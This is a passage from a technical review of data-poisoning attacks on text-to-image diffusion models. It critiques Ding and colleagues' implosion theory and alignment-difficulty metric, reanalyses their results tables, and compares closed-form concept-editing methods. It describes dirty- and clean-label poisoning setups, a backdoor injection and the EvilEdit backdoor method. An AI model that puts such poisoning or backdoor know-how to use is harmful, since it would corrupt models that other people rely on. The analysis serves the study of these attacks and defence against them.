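Ding and colleagues offer that argument as a conjecture. When an attacker poisons "bird" towards "chandelier", the word "bird" becomes linked to pictures of both, and to other concepts whose words or pictures resemble either. With enough poisoned concepts, these links spread until every concept, poisoned or not, is entangled with several others.

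According to the conjecture, at some level of AD the required mapping becomes too complex for any practical model to learn, so the model defaults to a weighted average of the images linked to each word. An average of embeddings for birds, chandeliers and bicycles might not correspond to any real image, so the picture would be meaningless.

The theorem assumes that concepts are perfectly separated, while the conjecture needs them to overlap so that damage can spread. The proof that AD rises therefore does not directly support the claim about entanglement. The evidence for averaging is also indirect, because other kinds of damage could produce the same noisy attention maps.

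Research on ordinary labelling errors gives a reason to doubt the averaging step. Na, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, worked out what a diffusion model learns if it trains perfectly on mislabelled images. They describe its output in terms of the score, the direction in which a noisy image should change to become more probable. The score is the predicted noise multiplied by a negative factor. For a label $\tilde{y}$ that is sometimes wrong, they prove that

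$$s(x_t, \tilde{y}) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid \tilde{y}, x_t)\, s_y(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy image, $s_y$ is the score that correctly labelled data would give for class $y$, and the weight $p(y \mid \tilde{y}, x_t)$ is the probability that the true class is $y$, given both the label and the noisy image.

This is an average of denoising directions, and its weights change as the picture develops. Suppose 60% of the pictures labelled "dog" show dogs and 40% show cats. At the start, the image is almost pure noise, so the weights are close to 60% and 40%. Once the image starts to look like a cat, the weight for cats rises towards 100%, and the remaining steps produce a cat. Na and colleagues illustrate this with two clusters of points and a label that is right 80% of the time. The weights are near 0.8 and 0.2 at the noisiest steps but close to 0 or 1 by the end.

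A perfectly trained model would therefore draw a normal dog about 60% of the time and a normal cat about 40% of the time, not a blend of the two. It would also draw "seashell" correctly if all the seashell captions were correct. *DELTA* proves a similar result for weak annotations, which give only partial or unreliable information about the true class.

Like the earlier proof, the one in *DELTA* (2025) assumes that labelling errors depend only on an image's true class.

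That assumption fits dirty-label poison reasonably well, but it fits clean-label poison less well because the attacker alters each picture individually. The formula also describes the score itself, whereas Stable Diffusion normally adds guidance, a step that exaggerates the prompt's influence on each prediction. Na and colleagues also find that, in practice, labelling errors reduce image quality as well as producing images of the wrong class. Still, their theorem shows that contradictory labels alone don't force a diffusion model to produce meaningless images. The graph model excludes this possibility because its one-to-one mapping allows only one image for each text.

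Implosion must then involve a failure to reach the ideal solution. Ding and colleagues attribute the failure to limited learning capacity. If they mean how much the network can store, this seems unlikely for fine-tuning, since the base models had already learned from more than 170 million samples and the heaviest poisoning added only 20,000 wrong ones. Training may also stop while the network is still partway between its old associations and the new ones. This would fit the six-legged dogs that appeared when Shan and colleagues used too few poisoned samples to replace a concept fully.

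Longer training on the same poisoned data could help distinguish these two explanations. If training stops too early, continuing it should bring back coherent pictures, though many would show the wrong object. If the network is too small, longer training wouldn't help much, but a larger network might.

Averaging could still happen inside the network. In a given layer, "bird" has the same key and value whether the developing image looks like a bird or a chandelier. Conflicting samples could pull these vectors to a position that suits none of them. A well-trained network could compensate in other layers, but a network undergoing disruptive fine-tuning might not. The conjecture is more plausible as a description of these vectors than of finished pictures.

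### What the theory cannot predict

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the level of AD at which a model implodes, because it depends on the model's architecture and its embedding spaces. A single imploded model therefore can't confirm or refute the theory. The theory does predict that, for the same base model and training method, data with a higher AD will cause more damage.

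AD values from different kinds of datasets aren't comparable either, because they depend on how the distances are distributed. For example, clean captioned images from LAION-Aesthetic have a feature term of about 0.51, since even a good caption is some distance from its image in CLIP's embedding space. For CIFAR10, Ding and colleagues set the distance to 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, so the feature term is 0 for clean data and equals the share of poisoned samples for poisoned data.

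The theory also doesn't cover further training of a model that is already poisoned. Such a model starts with distorted associations, while the formula assumes the ordinary similarities between text and images. The theory therefore doesn't apply to attempts to repair an imploded model with clean data, or to the successive injections by separate attackers that Wang and colleagues study. They adopt the view that implosion is a failure of alignment, but point out that the analysis doesn't show how to avoid it.

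## When the damage appears, and how well alignment difficulty predicts it

Ding and colleagues tested their theory by computing the alignment difficulty (AD) of each poisoned dataset and comparing it with the performance of the model trained on that dataset. They report a strong correlation. But AD also rises almost in step with the poison share, so most of their tests can't show whether AD predicts damage any better than the share alone.

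### AD and accuracy in Stable Diffusion 1.5

The first comparison uses the fine-tuned models from the main poisoning experiment. Accuracy here covers all 1,000 test concepts, and the two terms of alignment difficulty (AD) are shown before weighting.

| Poison | Poisoned concepts | Poison share | Feature term | Structure term | AD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.514 | 0.1493 | 0.441 | 0.90 |
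| Clean-label | 100 | 8% | 0.520 | 0.1478 | 0.446 | 0.726 |
| Clean-label | 250 | 20% | 0.531 | 0.1445 | 0.453 | 0.62 |
| Clean-label | 500 | 40% | 0.547 | 0.1369 | 0.465 | 0.566 |
| Dirty-label | 100 | 8% | 0.551 | 0.1475 | 0.470 | 0.654 |
| Dirty-label | 250 | 20% | 0.608 | 0.1463 | 0.515 | 0.433 |
| Dirty-label | 500 | 40% | 0.703 | 0.1440 | 0.592 | 0.357 |

Within each kind of poison, accuracy falls as AD rises, but plotting accuracy against AD is almost the same as plotting it against the poison share, $\rho$. The feature term is about $0.514 + 0.47\rho$ for dirty-label poison and $0.514 + 0.08\rho$ for clean-label poison. These two lines match all six measured values to within about 0.001.

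Comparing the two kinds of poison is a better test, because they have different ADs at the same share. AD correctly predicts that clean-label poison does less damage than an equal share of dirty-label poison, but the difference it predicts is too large. Clean-label poison of 500 concepts has an AD of 0.465, slightly below the 0.470 for dirty-label poison of 100 concepts, so it should do slightly less damage, but it did more (accuracy was 0.566, compared with 0.654). Clean-label poison of 250 concepts also did more damage than its AD predicts. A different value of $\alpha$ wouldn't fix either error, because both terms are lower for the clean-label data.

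Poisoning 100 concepts with clean-label poison raised alignment difficulty (AD) by only 0.005 but lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. Dirty-label poison raised AD by 0.029 and lowered accuracy by 25 points. Per unit of AD, the clean-label poison did about four times as much damage, probably because AD relies on CLIP, while clean-label poison targets the diffusion model's own image encoder.

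AD is still useful for ranking models. Ranking the seven models in the table by AD puts 19 of the 21 pairs in the right order. Ranking them by poison share puts 17 of 18 pairs in the right order and leaves the other three tied. AD orders those three correctly, which is its main advantage over counting poisoned samples.

### Why the structure term fell

The structure term of AD measures contradictions between samples. Poisoning 500 concepts raised it by 0.0019 in the simplified dataset used for the theorem. But in the real data, it fell by 0.0053 with dirty-label poison and by 0.0124 with clean-label poison.

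Ding and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that they chose the targets at random, so the changes go in many directions and may cancel out. The second is that clean data already has a complicated structure, and poisoned samples add relatively strong associations between text and images, which slightly lower the term. Cancellation could explain why the term barely changed, but not why it fell steadily for both kinds of poison. The second reason could explain a fall, but they don't test it.

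The way they made the poison might also explain it. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate the dirty-label images from simple prompts such as "a photo of" a chandelier, and the clean-label images had altered pixels. Both kinds replaced ordinary web images. Most comparisons in the structure term are between unrelated samples, so a change in the typical distance between pictures would shift the average even if every caption were correct. Researchers could check this by adding the same number of generated pictures with accurate captions and recalculating the term.

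With 500 dirty-label concepts, the fall lowers AD by only 0.001, while the feature term raises it by 0.151. But the fall doesn't fit well with the explanation of implosion, because measured contradiction fell as the damage increased.

### Gradual or sudden damage

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy fell fastest at the start. As the dirty-label share rose from 0% to 8%, accuracy dropped by about 3.1 percentage points for each point of poison. The rate was 1.8 between 8% and 20%, and only 0.4 between 20% and 40%. This differs from what might happen if, as Ding and colleagues suggest, a model implodes once alignment difficulty passes some limit. Accuracy might then hold up for a while before dropping sharply.

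There could be a threshold at a lower dose, because the experiments included no models with between 1 and 100 poisoned concepts. Untouched concepts did fairly well in the control with one poisoned concept, so the steep part of the decline could begin anywhere between a 1% and an 8% share. The flattening at high shares may be partly an artefact of the test, if some images pass the CLIP cutoff whatever the model draws.

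### The same poison in other models

Ding and colleagues repeated the dirty-label experiment with Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, and models trained from scratch. At each poison level, alignment difficulty (AD) differs by at most 0.001 across the models. Each cell below gives accuracy, then utility (which also requires a passing aesthetic score).

| Poisoned concepts | AD | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | From scratch |
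|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.441 | 0.90 / 0.884 | 0.912 / 0.891 | 0.882 / 0.877 | 0.762 / 0.728 |
| 100 | 0.470 | 0.654 / 0.576 | 0.854 / 0.181 | 0.564 / 0.495 | 0.637 / 0.522 |
| 250 | 0.515 | 0.433 / 0.416 | 0.814 / 0.170 | 0.519 / 0.456 | 0.540 / 0.468 |
| 500 | 0.592 | 0.357 / 0.356 | 0.715 / 0.116 | 0.473 / 0.384 | 0.518 / 0.478 |

The damage varies a great deal between models, so a developer can't use AD alone to estimate how much a dataset would harm a particular model. This variation is consistent with the theory, which allows each model its own limit.

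Poison degrades SDXL faster than Stable Diffusion 1.5, as Ding and colleagues write, when 100 concepts are poisoned, but with 250 or 500, SDXL does better on both measures. By contrast, Shan and colleagues' SDXL model scored almost as badly as random noise after they poisoned 500 concepts. Their poison share, a third or a half, was not very different from Ding and colleagues' 40%, and their clean-label poison should have been milder. Differences in training, such as its length, may explain much of the gap.

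Stable Diffusion 2.1 kept the highest accuracy but had by far the lowest utility. With 100 poisoned concepts, only 28.8% of its images passed the aesthetic test. The reported percentages imply that about 95% of the images that failed this test still passed the CLIP test, compared with 63% of the images that passed it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 mostly failed in the opposite way, by producing images that looked acceptable but didn't match their prompts.

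The CLIP test was probably passing images it should have failed, since the single blocks of colour can't show the right object. Its cutoff came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and may not suit the strange images from a damaged 2.1 model. Taken at face value, the test results would mean that Stable Diffusion 2.1 still connected words to the right objects but drew them badly, and Ding and colleagues do describe some of its images as blurry.

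The models trained from scratch used 150,000 pairs instead of 50,000. One passage in the paper gives 40 poisoned samples per concept, as before, but the AD values fit only if there were 120, which keeps the poisoned share of the data the same. With 500 poisoned concepts, accuracy was 32% below that of the clean model, compared with 60% for the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. This fits the idea that fine-tuning does more harm because it disrupts earlier associations, but the clean model trained from scratch was also weaker, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

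From 250 to 500 poisoned concepts, AD rose more than it had in either earlier step, but the models trained from scratch hardly got worse. Accuracy fell by two points and utility rose by one. Ding and colleagues examined attention maps from one of these models, trained with 500 poisoned concepts. The maps for "apple", which they had poisoned to produce hats, and "turtle", which they had not poisoned, were both scattered noise. Yet about half of the model's images passed the CLIP test. Either a model can draw a recognisable object even when its averaged attention map looks like noise, or the CLIP test is too lenient.

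The run with less common words adds little evidence about how well AD predicts utility, because the differences in both are small. Its data had an AD of 0.599, compared with 0.592 for the most frequent nouns, so utility should have been slightly lower, but it was slightly higher.

### The decoder conjecture

Ding and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL are fragile because of their decoders. Version 2.1 has the same image encoder as version 1.5, but its developers fine-tuned the decoder on high-quality images. The developers of SDXL retrained both the encoder and the decoder on such images. This extra training may have made the decoders worse at handling unusual latents. When a damaged denoising network produces a latent unlike that of any real picture, the older decoder might still turn it into something like a picture, while a newer one produces a block of colour.

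This is a conjecture, based partly on practitioners' reports that these models are unstable. It could explain why the damage looks worse in some models, but not how the damage starts, because the decoder runs only after the denoising network has finished. It also fits the results poorly. The share of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images that passed the aesthetic test fell from 95% to 29% with the first 100 poisoned concepts, then stayed there up to 500. If more poison produced stranger latents, the decoder should have done progressively worse. SDXL had no comparable collapse, with 74% of its images passing at 100 concepts, but it differs from version 1.5 in more than its decoder.

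Researchers could test the idea for Stable Diffusion 2.1 by passing latents from an imploded 2.1 model through the 1.5 decoder, which accepts the same latent format because the two versions share an image encoder. If the blocks of colour turned into blurry or mismatched pictures, the newer decoder would be at fault. If they remained blocks of colour, the latents themselves would be empty.

### CIFAR10: ten classes and a doubtful number

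Ding and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on CIFAR10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images. The captions were just class names. Each class had 5,000 correctly labelled images, and to poison a class, they added 3,000 images of other things under its name. They then used a separate image classifier to check whether each generated picture showed the requested class.

| Poisoned classes | Poison share | AD | Accuracy, untouched | Accuracy, poisoned | Accuracy, all |
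|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.138 | 0.964 | – | 0.964 |
| 2 | 11% | 0.210 | 0.620 | 0.803 | 0.657 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.282 | 0.679 | 0.471 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 26% | 0.342 | 0.680 | 0.335 | 0.473 |
| 8 | 32% | 0.391 | 0.874 | 0.414 | 0.452 |
| 10 | 38% | 0.433 | – | 0.434 | 0.434 |

Accuracy for all classes falls steadily as AD rises, but this is partly because more of the tested classes are poisoned. Accuracy for the untouched classes fell 34 points when two other classes were poisoned, then stayed level or improved. Ding and colleagues conclude that these models did not implode, probably because a standard model can easily learn ten simple associations. They attribute the uneven results to known differences in difficulty between CIFAR10 classes.

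The accuracy of 0.874 for the last two untouched classes is the best evidence that they were not damaged, but it is inconsistent with the rest of its row. The test used 1,000 images per class, so two classes at 0.874 and eight at 0.414 would give an overall accuracy of 0.506, not 0.452. The other rows are consistent. If the 0.874 is the mistake, the untouched classes scored about 0.604, close to their scores in the other poisoned runs.

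These models did not learn the poisoned data well. Na and colleagues' theorem implies that a perfectly trained model would draw the untouched classes correctly and get a poisoned class right about 62.5% of the time, because 5,000 of its 8,000 images have the correct label. Instead, the untouched classes lost up to a third of their accuracy, and the poisoned ones scored well below 62.5% in most runs. Evidently, a vocabulary of only ten words didn't keep the damage from spreading beyond the poisoned classes. The classifier results don't show whether the wrong images were incoherent or clearly showed another class.

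In this dataset, the structure term did rise as more classes were poisoned, from 0.621 with two to 0.663 with ten. Contradictions are easier to detect with ten poisoned classes because a larger fraction of comparisons involve two conflicting samples. But the clean dataset had the highest value, 0.690, so even here the term didn't distinguish clean from poisoned data in the way the theory predicts.

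### ImageNet: damage without contradictory labels

For the ImageNet experiment, Ding and colleagues first trained a model on 1.2 million correctly captioned images from all 1,000 classes. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 image-caption pairs, 50 from each of 100 classes. They mislabelled all 50 pairs in each poisoned class, so poisoning 10, 50 or 100 classes meant that 10%, 50% or 100% of the pairs were mislabelled.

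| Poisoned classes | Poison share | Structure term | AD | Accuracy, untouched | Accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.126 | 0.354 | 0.735 | – |
| 10 | 10% | 0.127 | 0.397 | 0.724 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.129 | 0.569 | 0.567 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.126 | 0.773 | 0.190 | 0.000 |

Poisoning 10 classes had the effect of ordinary targeted poisoning. The model almost never drew those classes correctly, while its accuracy on the others fell by only one percentage point. Ding and colleagues report implosion when they poisoned more than 50 classes. Images of the unpoisoned classes "collie" and "perfume" and their attention maps deteriorated, much as those for "seashell" and "balloon" had in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

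Here the damage accelerated as the poison increased. Accuracy on untouched classes fell by about 0.1 percentage points for each point of poison between 0% and 10%, and by about 0.75 for each point between 50% and 100%. This is the opposite of the pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it fits the idea of a limit somewhat better.

In the last row, all 100 classes in the fine-tuning data were poisoned. The 900 untouched classes had no fine-tuning pairs, yet their accuracy fell from 0.735 to 0.190. Each poisoned class had its own target and no correct pairs left, so its name was consistently paired with the wrong kind of picture. The structure term had returned to 0.126, the same as for clean data. Fine-tuning can apparently wreck a model even when the class labels in the new data don't contradict each other. The new data does contradict what the model learned earlier, but AD can't measure this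 because it compares the fine-tuning samples only with each other and with what CLIP scores as a good match.

The captions may still contain some contradictions. Ding and colleagues used the captioning model BLIP to write a sentence about each image, guided by its class label. If a poisoned pair combines a caption such as "a collie lying on the grass" with a picture of a perfume bottle, it teaches the model something wrong about "grass" and "lying" as well as "collie". The next caption that mentions grass might be paired with a picture of a bridge. Through such shared words, poison could reach classes that no poisoned caption names. The captions in the Stable Diffusion experiments came from LAION-Aesthetic and would have had the same effect, while the one-word labels in CIFAR10 would not. A test could compare full captions with bare class names on the same images.

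### Vocabulary, poison share or number of poisoned samples

Only the ImageNet model imploded. Ding and colleagues suggest that its larger vocabulary explains this, since ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR10, but the two experiments also differ greatly in training. The CIFAR10 models were trained from scratch on mostly correct labels, while the ImageNet model was already trained and was then trained further with only wrong labels for its poisoned classes.

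The ImageNet and Stable Diffusion 1.5 experiments are easier to compare because both fine-tuned an existing model with a similar number of poisoned samples per concept (50 and 40). Here are their results in order of total poisoned samples, using the dirty-label runs for Stable Diffusion.

| Experiment | Poisoned concepts | Poisoned samples | Poison share | Accuracy lost on untouched concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
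| ImageNet | 10 | 500 | 10% | 1 point |
| ImageNet | 50 | 2,500 | 50% | 17 points |
| SD 1.5 | 100 | 4,000 | 8% | 24 points |
| ImageNet | 100 | 5,000 | 100% | 55 points |
| SD 1.5 | 250 | 10,000 | 20% | 47 points |
| SD 1.5 | 500 | 20,000 | 40% | 56 points |

The poison share predicts damage poorly across the two experiments, since an 8% share damaged Stable Diffusion more than a 50% share damaged the ImageNet model. The number of poisoned concepts and the number of poisoned samples both predict it much better, but they rise together, so we can't separate their effects here. AD doesn't help either, because its values aren't comparable between datasets.

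The total number of mislabelled samples may matter because each one pushes the weights in a wrong direction during fine-tuning. 10,000 of them should move the weights further than 500, even if the smaller set has a higher proportion of poison. AD can't reflect this because it is an average over the data. The CIFAR10 results also suggest that a model can be damaged without many poisoned concepts. Poisoning only two classes, with 6,000 mislabelled samples, lowered accuracy on the untouched classes by 34 points. But the models, accuracy tests and training lengths all differ, so these comparisons only suggest this explanation.

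### Which untouched concepts suffer most

AD gives one number for a whole dataset, so it can't predict which untouched concepts will be damaged most. The similarity measure in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models Using Benign Prompts* (2023) might. The paper describes attacks that make harmless prompts produce hateful memes, and finds that the poison can spread to prompts that nobody targeted, which it attributes to conceptual similarity. To measure how similar two prompts were, the researchers generated 100 images for each with the original model and compared the images' embeddings.

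Comparing pictures in this way could reveal links that the text alone would miss, such as between two words that are far apart in CLIP's text embeddings but lead to similar pictures. In an imploded model, one could check whether untouched concepts that look like many poisoned ones do worse than visually distinctive ones. A clear difference would suggest that implosion is the sum of many local effects. If all untouched concepts suffered about equally, general damage to the model would be a more likely cause. Ding and colleagues report averages over untouched concepts, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

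### Diffusion transformers

All of these results come from U-Net models, but many newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, are diffusion transformers. A U-Net uses the same encoded prompt at every layer. These transformers process text and image tokens together in the same attention operation, so the internal representation of "bird" can change during generation.

Poison can still redirect single concepts in such models. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) poisoned the fine-tuning data of Stable Diffusion 3.5 so that prompts for a joker produced pictures of Donald Trump. The effect gradually weakened when they continued training on clean "joker" prompts with a reward model trained on human preferences. Of the 14 image generators they surveyed, every one with a public technical report since August 2025 had used this kind of preference training.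 The models that Ding and colleagues tested had no such stage after poisoning, so their results may overstate the damage that would remain in a newer model at release, although weakening one false association is much easier than restoring a model that has lost hundreds of correct ones.

Many concepts in a diffusion transformer can also be changed without obvious harm. Wang and colleagues injected backdoors into Stable Diffusion 3.5 and still measured a clean accuracy of 92.1% with their CLIP test. However, they designed their method to avoid implosion, so the result doesn't show how the model would respond to ordinary poison.

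Repeating the dirty-label experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5 would test the model and help test the explanations for implosion. AD would stay the same because the data would not change. If implosion happens because conflicting samples pull a word's fixed keys and values towards a useless compromise, a transformer might be less susceptible, since its text representations can adapt to the image. If it happens simply because thousands of wrong examples push the weights away from a good solution, changing the type of attention should matter much less.

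## How edits to shared attention weights interfere with each other

Poisoned data changes a model through training, so it is hard to tell whether contradictory examples cause the damage or whether any large change to the weights would cause it. Closed-form edits help separate these explanations because they change the key and value matrices without training on captioned images.

### The equation behind an edit

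Let $c_i$ be the embedding of a word to edit, $W_{\text{old}}$ a key or value matrix, and $v_i^*$ the output that the editor wants for that word. TIME, the method that Orgad and colleagues used to make roses blue, chooses the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \|Wc_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W_{\text{old}}\|^2.$$

The sum measures how far the edited words still are from their new outputs. The other term, scaled by the constant $\lambda$, penalises any change to the weights. This penalty is equally strong in all directions, so it protects the embedding of a common word no better than a direction that no word's embedding lies along.

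The method from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, called UCE, replaces the general penalty with a list of words to preserve. If $E$ is the set of edited words and $P$ the set of preserved ones, UCE minimises

$$\sum_{i \in E}\|Wc_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j \in P}\|Wc_j - W_{\text{old}}c_j\|^2.$$

This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. Written as a change to the old matrix, the solution is

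$$W - W_{\text{old}} = \Big(\sum_{i \in E}(v_i^* - W_{\text{old}}c_i)\,c_i^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_ic_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} c_jc_j^T\Big)^{-1}.$$

The left factor adds up the requested changes. The inverse corrects for overlap between embeddings and shrinks the change along directions that many of the listed embeddings share. The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the whole embedding space, so UCE also adds a preservation term for each coordinate axis.

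The choice of $v_i^*$ determines the kind of edit. To erase an artist, the editor gives the artist's name the output of the word "art". To make a model draw more female doctors, the editor moves the output of "doctor" slightly towards "female". EvilEdit, a method for planting backdoors, also uses a closed-form edit.

### A small example

Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the matrix has one row, $w = (1, 1)$, so that a word with embedding $c$ has a single number, $w \cdot c$, as its output. Let "cat" be $(1, 0)$, "car" be $(0, 1)$, and "toy" be $(0.6, 0.8)$. The outputs are 1, 1 and 1.4.

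An editor now erases "cat" by setting its output to zero with the smallest possible change to the weights. The new weights are $(0, 1)$. The output of "car" is still 1, but the output of "toy" has dropped from 1.4 to 0.8, although nobody edited it. If the editor erases "car" as well, the weights become $(0, 0)$, and the output of every word is zero, including "toy".

A preserve list helps but doesn't remove the interference. If the editor erases "cat" and preserves "toy", the weights $(0, 1.75)$ satisfy both constraints exactly, but the output for "car", which was on neither list, rises from 1 to 1.75. Erasing both "cat" and "car" while preserving "toy" puts three constraints on two weights, and they can't all be met. UCE's objective then gives the compromise $(0.42, 0.56)$. The output is still 0.42 for "cat" and 0.56 for "car", while the output for "toy" falls to 0.7, half its original value.

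### From two directions to hundreds

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a token's embedding has 768 numbers, so each key or value matrix has 768 independent input directions. Once an editor has fixed the outputs of 768 independent words exactly (two in the example), those outputs determine what every other word produces.

Interference can become severe long before the directions run out, because embeddings overlap. Suppose every pair of words has the same cosine similarity $r$, and an editor shifts the outputs of $n$ words by the same amount, again with the smallest possible change to the matrix. The output of an untouched word then shifts by the fraction

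$$\frac{nr}{1 - r + nr}$$

of that amount. With a similarity of 0.3, the fraction is 30% after one edit, 81% after ten and 98% after 100. If the shifts point in unrelated directions instead, they mostly cancel, and the typical fraction after 100 edits is only about 10%. Replacing 100 artists' names with "art" is partly a shared shift, because it removes whatever the names have in common.

Another problem is that edits must be larger when similar words need different treatment. To change one word's output while leaving another's unchanged, the change to the matrix must be $1/\sin\theta$ times as large as it would be without that constraint, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two embeddings. This factor is 1.25 for "cat" and "toy", and about 7 for two words with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Erasing one celebrity while preserving another may therefore take a large change, which also alters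 the outputs for words on neither the erase list nor the preserve list.

Real models differ from the example in several ways. Each word has a long vector of outputs in each of 16 cross-attention layers, and an edit normally replaces these outputs rather than setting them to zero. The softmax and the later layers can absorb small shifts, so images may look fine at first even though the weights are changing. The text encoder also blends each word with the words before it. The embeddings of "car" in "red car" and "bus" in "red bus" both contain some information about "red", so an edit to one phrase can affect the other.

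### Side effects of a few edits

Overlap should harm similar concepts most, even after a single edit. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* with 5,056 prompts that combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, such as "a small red wooden car". They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with six methods, including UCE and MACE, and used image classifiers and question-answering models to check whether the requested objects appeared.

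Before erasure, about 92% of images for the concepts that should have survived were correct. Afterwards, 65% to 68% were correct with UCE, 55% to 58% with MACE, and as few as 53% with other methods. Accuracy was lowest for the concepts most similar to the erased one. For example, after "red car" was erased, a prompt for a red bus produced a white bus.

Saha and colleagues also measured attribute leakage, in which a property meant for one object appears on another. After they erased "couch", the prompt "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant" produced two blue potted plants. Leakage increased by 17% to 26%, depending on the method, possibly because the word "blue" keeps its own key and value after the edit and so affects other objects when the couch is missing.

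Tests with less similar concepts found much less harm. In one test, UCE erased ten object classes one at a time, including churches, golf balls and French horns, without a preserve list. On average, 79.8% of images of the other nine classes were correct, compared with 78.2% before editing. Erasing all ten at once lowered the CLIP score on COCO captions only from 31.32 to 31.02 (scores in this section are multiplied by 100). This contrast with the red bus would be expected if overlap causes the damage, but the two tests also used different prompts.

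The effects of a few edits can add up. In *SPEED*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used UCE to erase Snoopy, then Snoopy and Mickey Mouse, then those two and SpongeBob. The FID between the edited and original models' pictures of Pikachu, whom they had not erased, rose from 19.1 to 23.5 to 29.2. A higher FID here means that the pictures changed more, but not necessarily that they got worse. Named characters and people seem especially likely to be affected. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Towards Robust and Scalable Knowledge Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write that editing a single fact can alter other named entities, and that frequent updates make this worse.

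### UCE from one erasure to a thousand

UCE's developers measured its limits with a pool of 1,000 artists. They erased some, put the rest on the preserve list, and then generated images for COCO captions. The table below compares these images with the original model's images for the same prompts and random seeds, using LPIPS, an estimate of how different two images look to a person.

| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | LPIPS | FID |
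|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 31.32 | – | 14.49 |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 0.05 | 14.37 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 0.13 | 15.56 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 0.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 0.30 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 0.44 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 0.47 | 85.48 |

CLIP score and FID barely changed through the first 50 erasures, then worsened sharply somewhere between 100 and 500. LPIPS rose from the start, so each batch of edits changed the images, even while the model still produced acceptable pictures that matched their captions. In the poisoned Stable Diffusion 1.5 models, by contrast, accuracy fell fastest at the lowest doses tested.

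Every extra erasure in this table also removes a name from the preserve list, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the number of edits. Other tests suggest that the list matters a great deal. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, also used UCE to erase 100 artists, but with only 100 other artists to retain. The CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 19.17 and FID rose from 14.04 to 77.72, about as bad as 500 erasures in the developers' own test, where 100 erasures had left the model nearly intact. An experiment with a fixed preserve list and a growing number of erasures would show how much damage the edits do by themselves.

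Erasing celebrities is even harder. Li and colleagues erased 10, 50 and 100 of them from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several methods, then used a face recogniser to check images of 100 other celebrities. Each cell below gives the share of these images that the recogniser identified correctly, then the CLIP score on COCO captions. RECE is another closed-form method.

| Celebrities erased | UCE | RECE | MACE | SPEED |
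|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% / 26.5 | 89.7% / 26.5 | 89.7% / 26.5 | 89.7% / 26.5 |
| 10 | 71.2% / 24.1 | 67.4% / 16.8 | 87.7% / 26.4 | 89.1% / 26.5 |
| 50 | 31.9% / 13.5 | 19.8% / 13.5 | 84.3% / 25.5 | 88.5% / 26.5 |
| 100 | 20.9% / 13.5 | 23.7% / 12.1 | 80.2% / 24.8 | 85.5% / 26.2 |

UCE broke down with only 50 erasures, far fewer than the 768 directions available, so a shortage of directions can't explain the collapse by itself. Overlap between embeddings is a better explanation. Celebrity names probably have similar embeddings, and separating the erased names from the preserved ones would take large changes to the weights.

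The size of each edit also seems to matter. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Xiong, Wu et al., 2024) used UCE to balance the gender of 37 professions. The CLIP score fell only from 26.62 to 26.59, and FID improved slightly, from 13.93 to 13.69. These edits change each word's output slightly, whereas an erasure replaces it. UCE also protects each profession once it is balanced, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

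### Whether an over-edited model has imploded

Another test by Xiong and colleagues makes it unlikely that UCE's low score on COCO captions reflects attractive pictures of the wrong things. They collected 140 names that Stable Diffusion misunderstands, such as "snowbird", and edited each to match a name that works, such as "junco". They also gave UCE a list of 200 ImageNet classes to preserve.

After the edits, an image classifier's average confidence in the intended class, such as a junco for "snowbird", fell by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas successful edits would have raised it. For unedited classes, its confidence in the correct class fell by 0.75. The CLIP score dropped from 26.62 to 12.71, and FID rose from 13.93 to 138.42. The model drew neither the new concepts nor the unedited ones, which fits implosion much better than it fits successful but misplaced edits.

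It is still uncertain whether the attention maps for untouched words turn into scattered noise, as they did in the models that Ding and colleagues poisoned, because scores and classifiers can't show this. Scattered attention alone wouldn't prove implosion either, since Saha and colleagues saw attention spread over irrelevant regions after ordinary erasures, in cases where the erased object still appeared.

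The damage UCE does when it erases many artists must come from how it changes the weights, not from the loss of the artists. Xiong and colleagues' method, EMCID, erased 1,000 artists' styles with a negligible change in CLIP score and FID, while UCE corrupted the model by 500 at the latest. This is strong evidence against the suggestion by UCE's developers that a model needs "a critical mass of artists" to keep its general abilities, and that erasing more than 500 removes something essential.

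Closed-form edits conflict in a sense, because they require incompatible changes to the same matrix. The conflict doesn't come from mismatched captions and images, since these edits use no training data, and alignment difficulty is undefined for them for the same reason.

### How MACE and EMCID last longer

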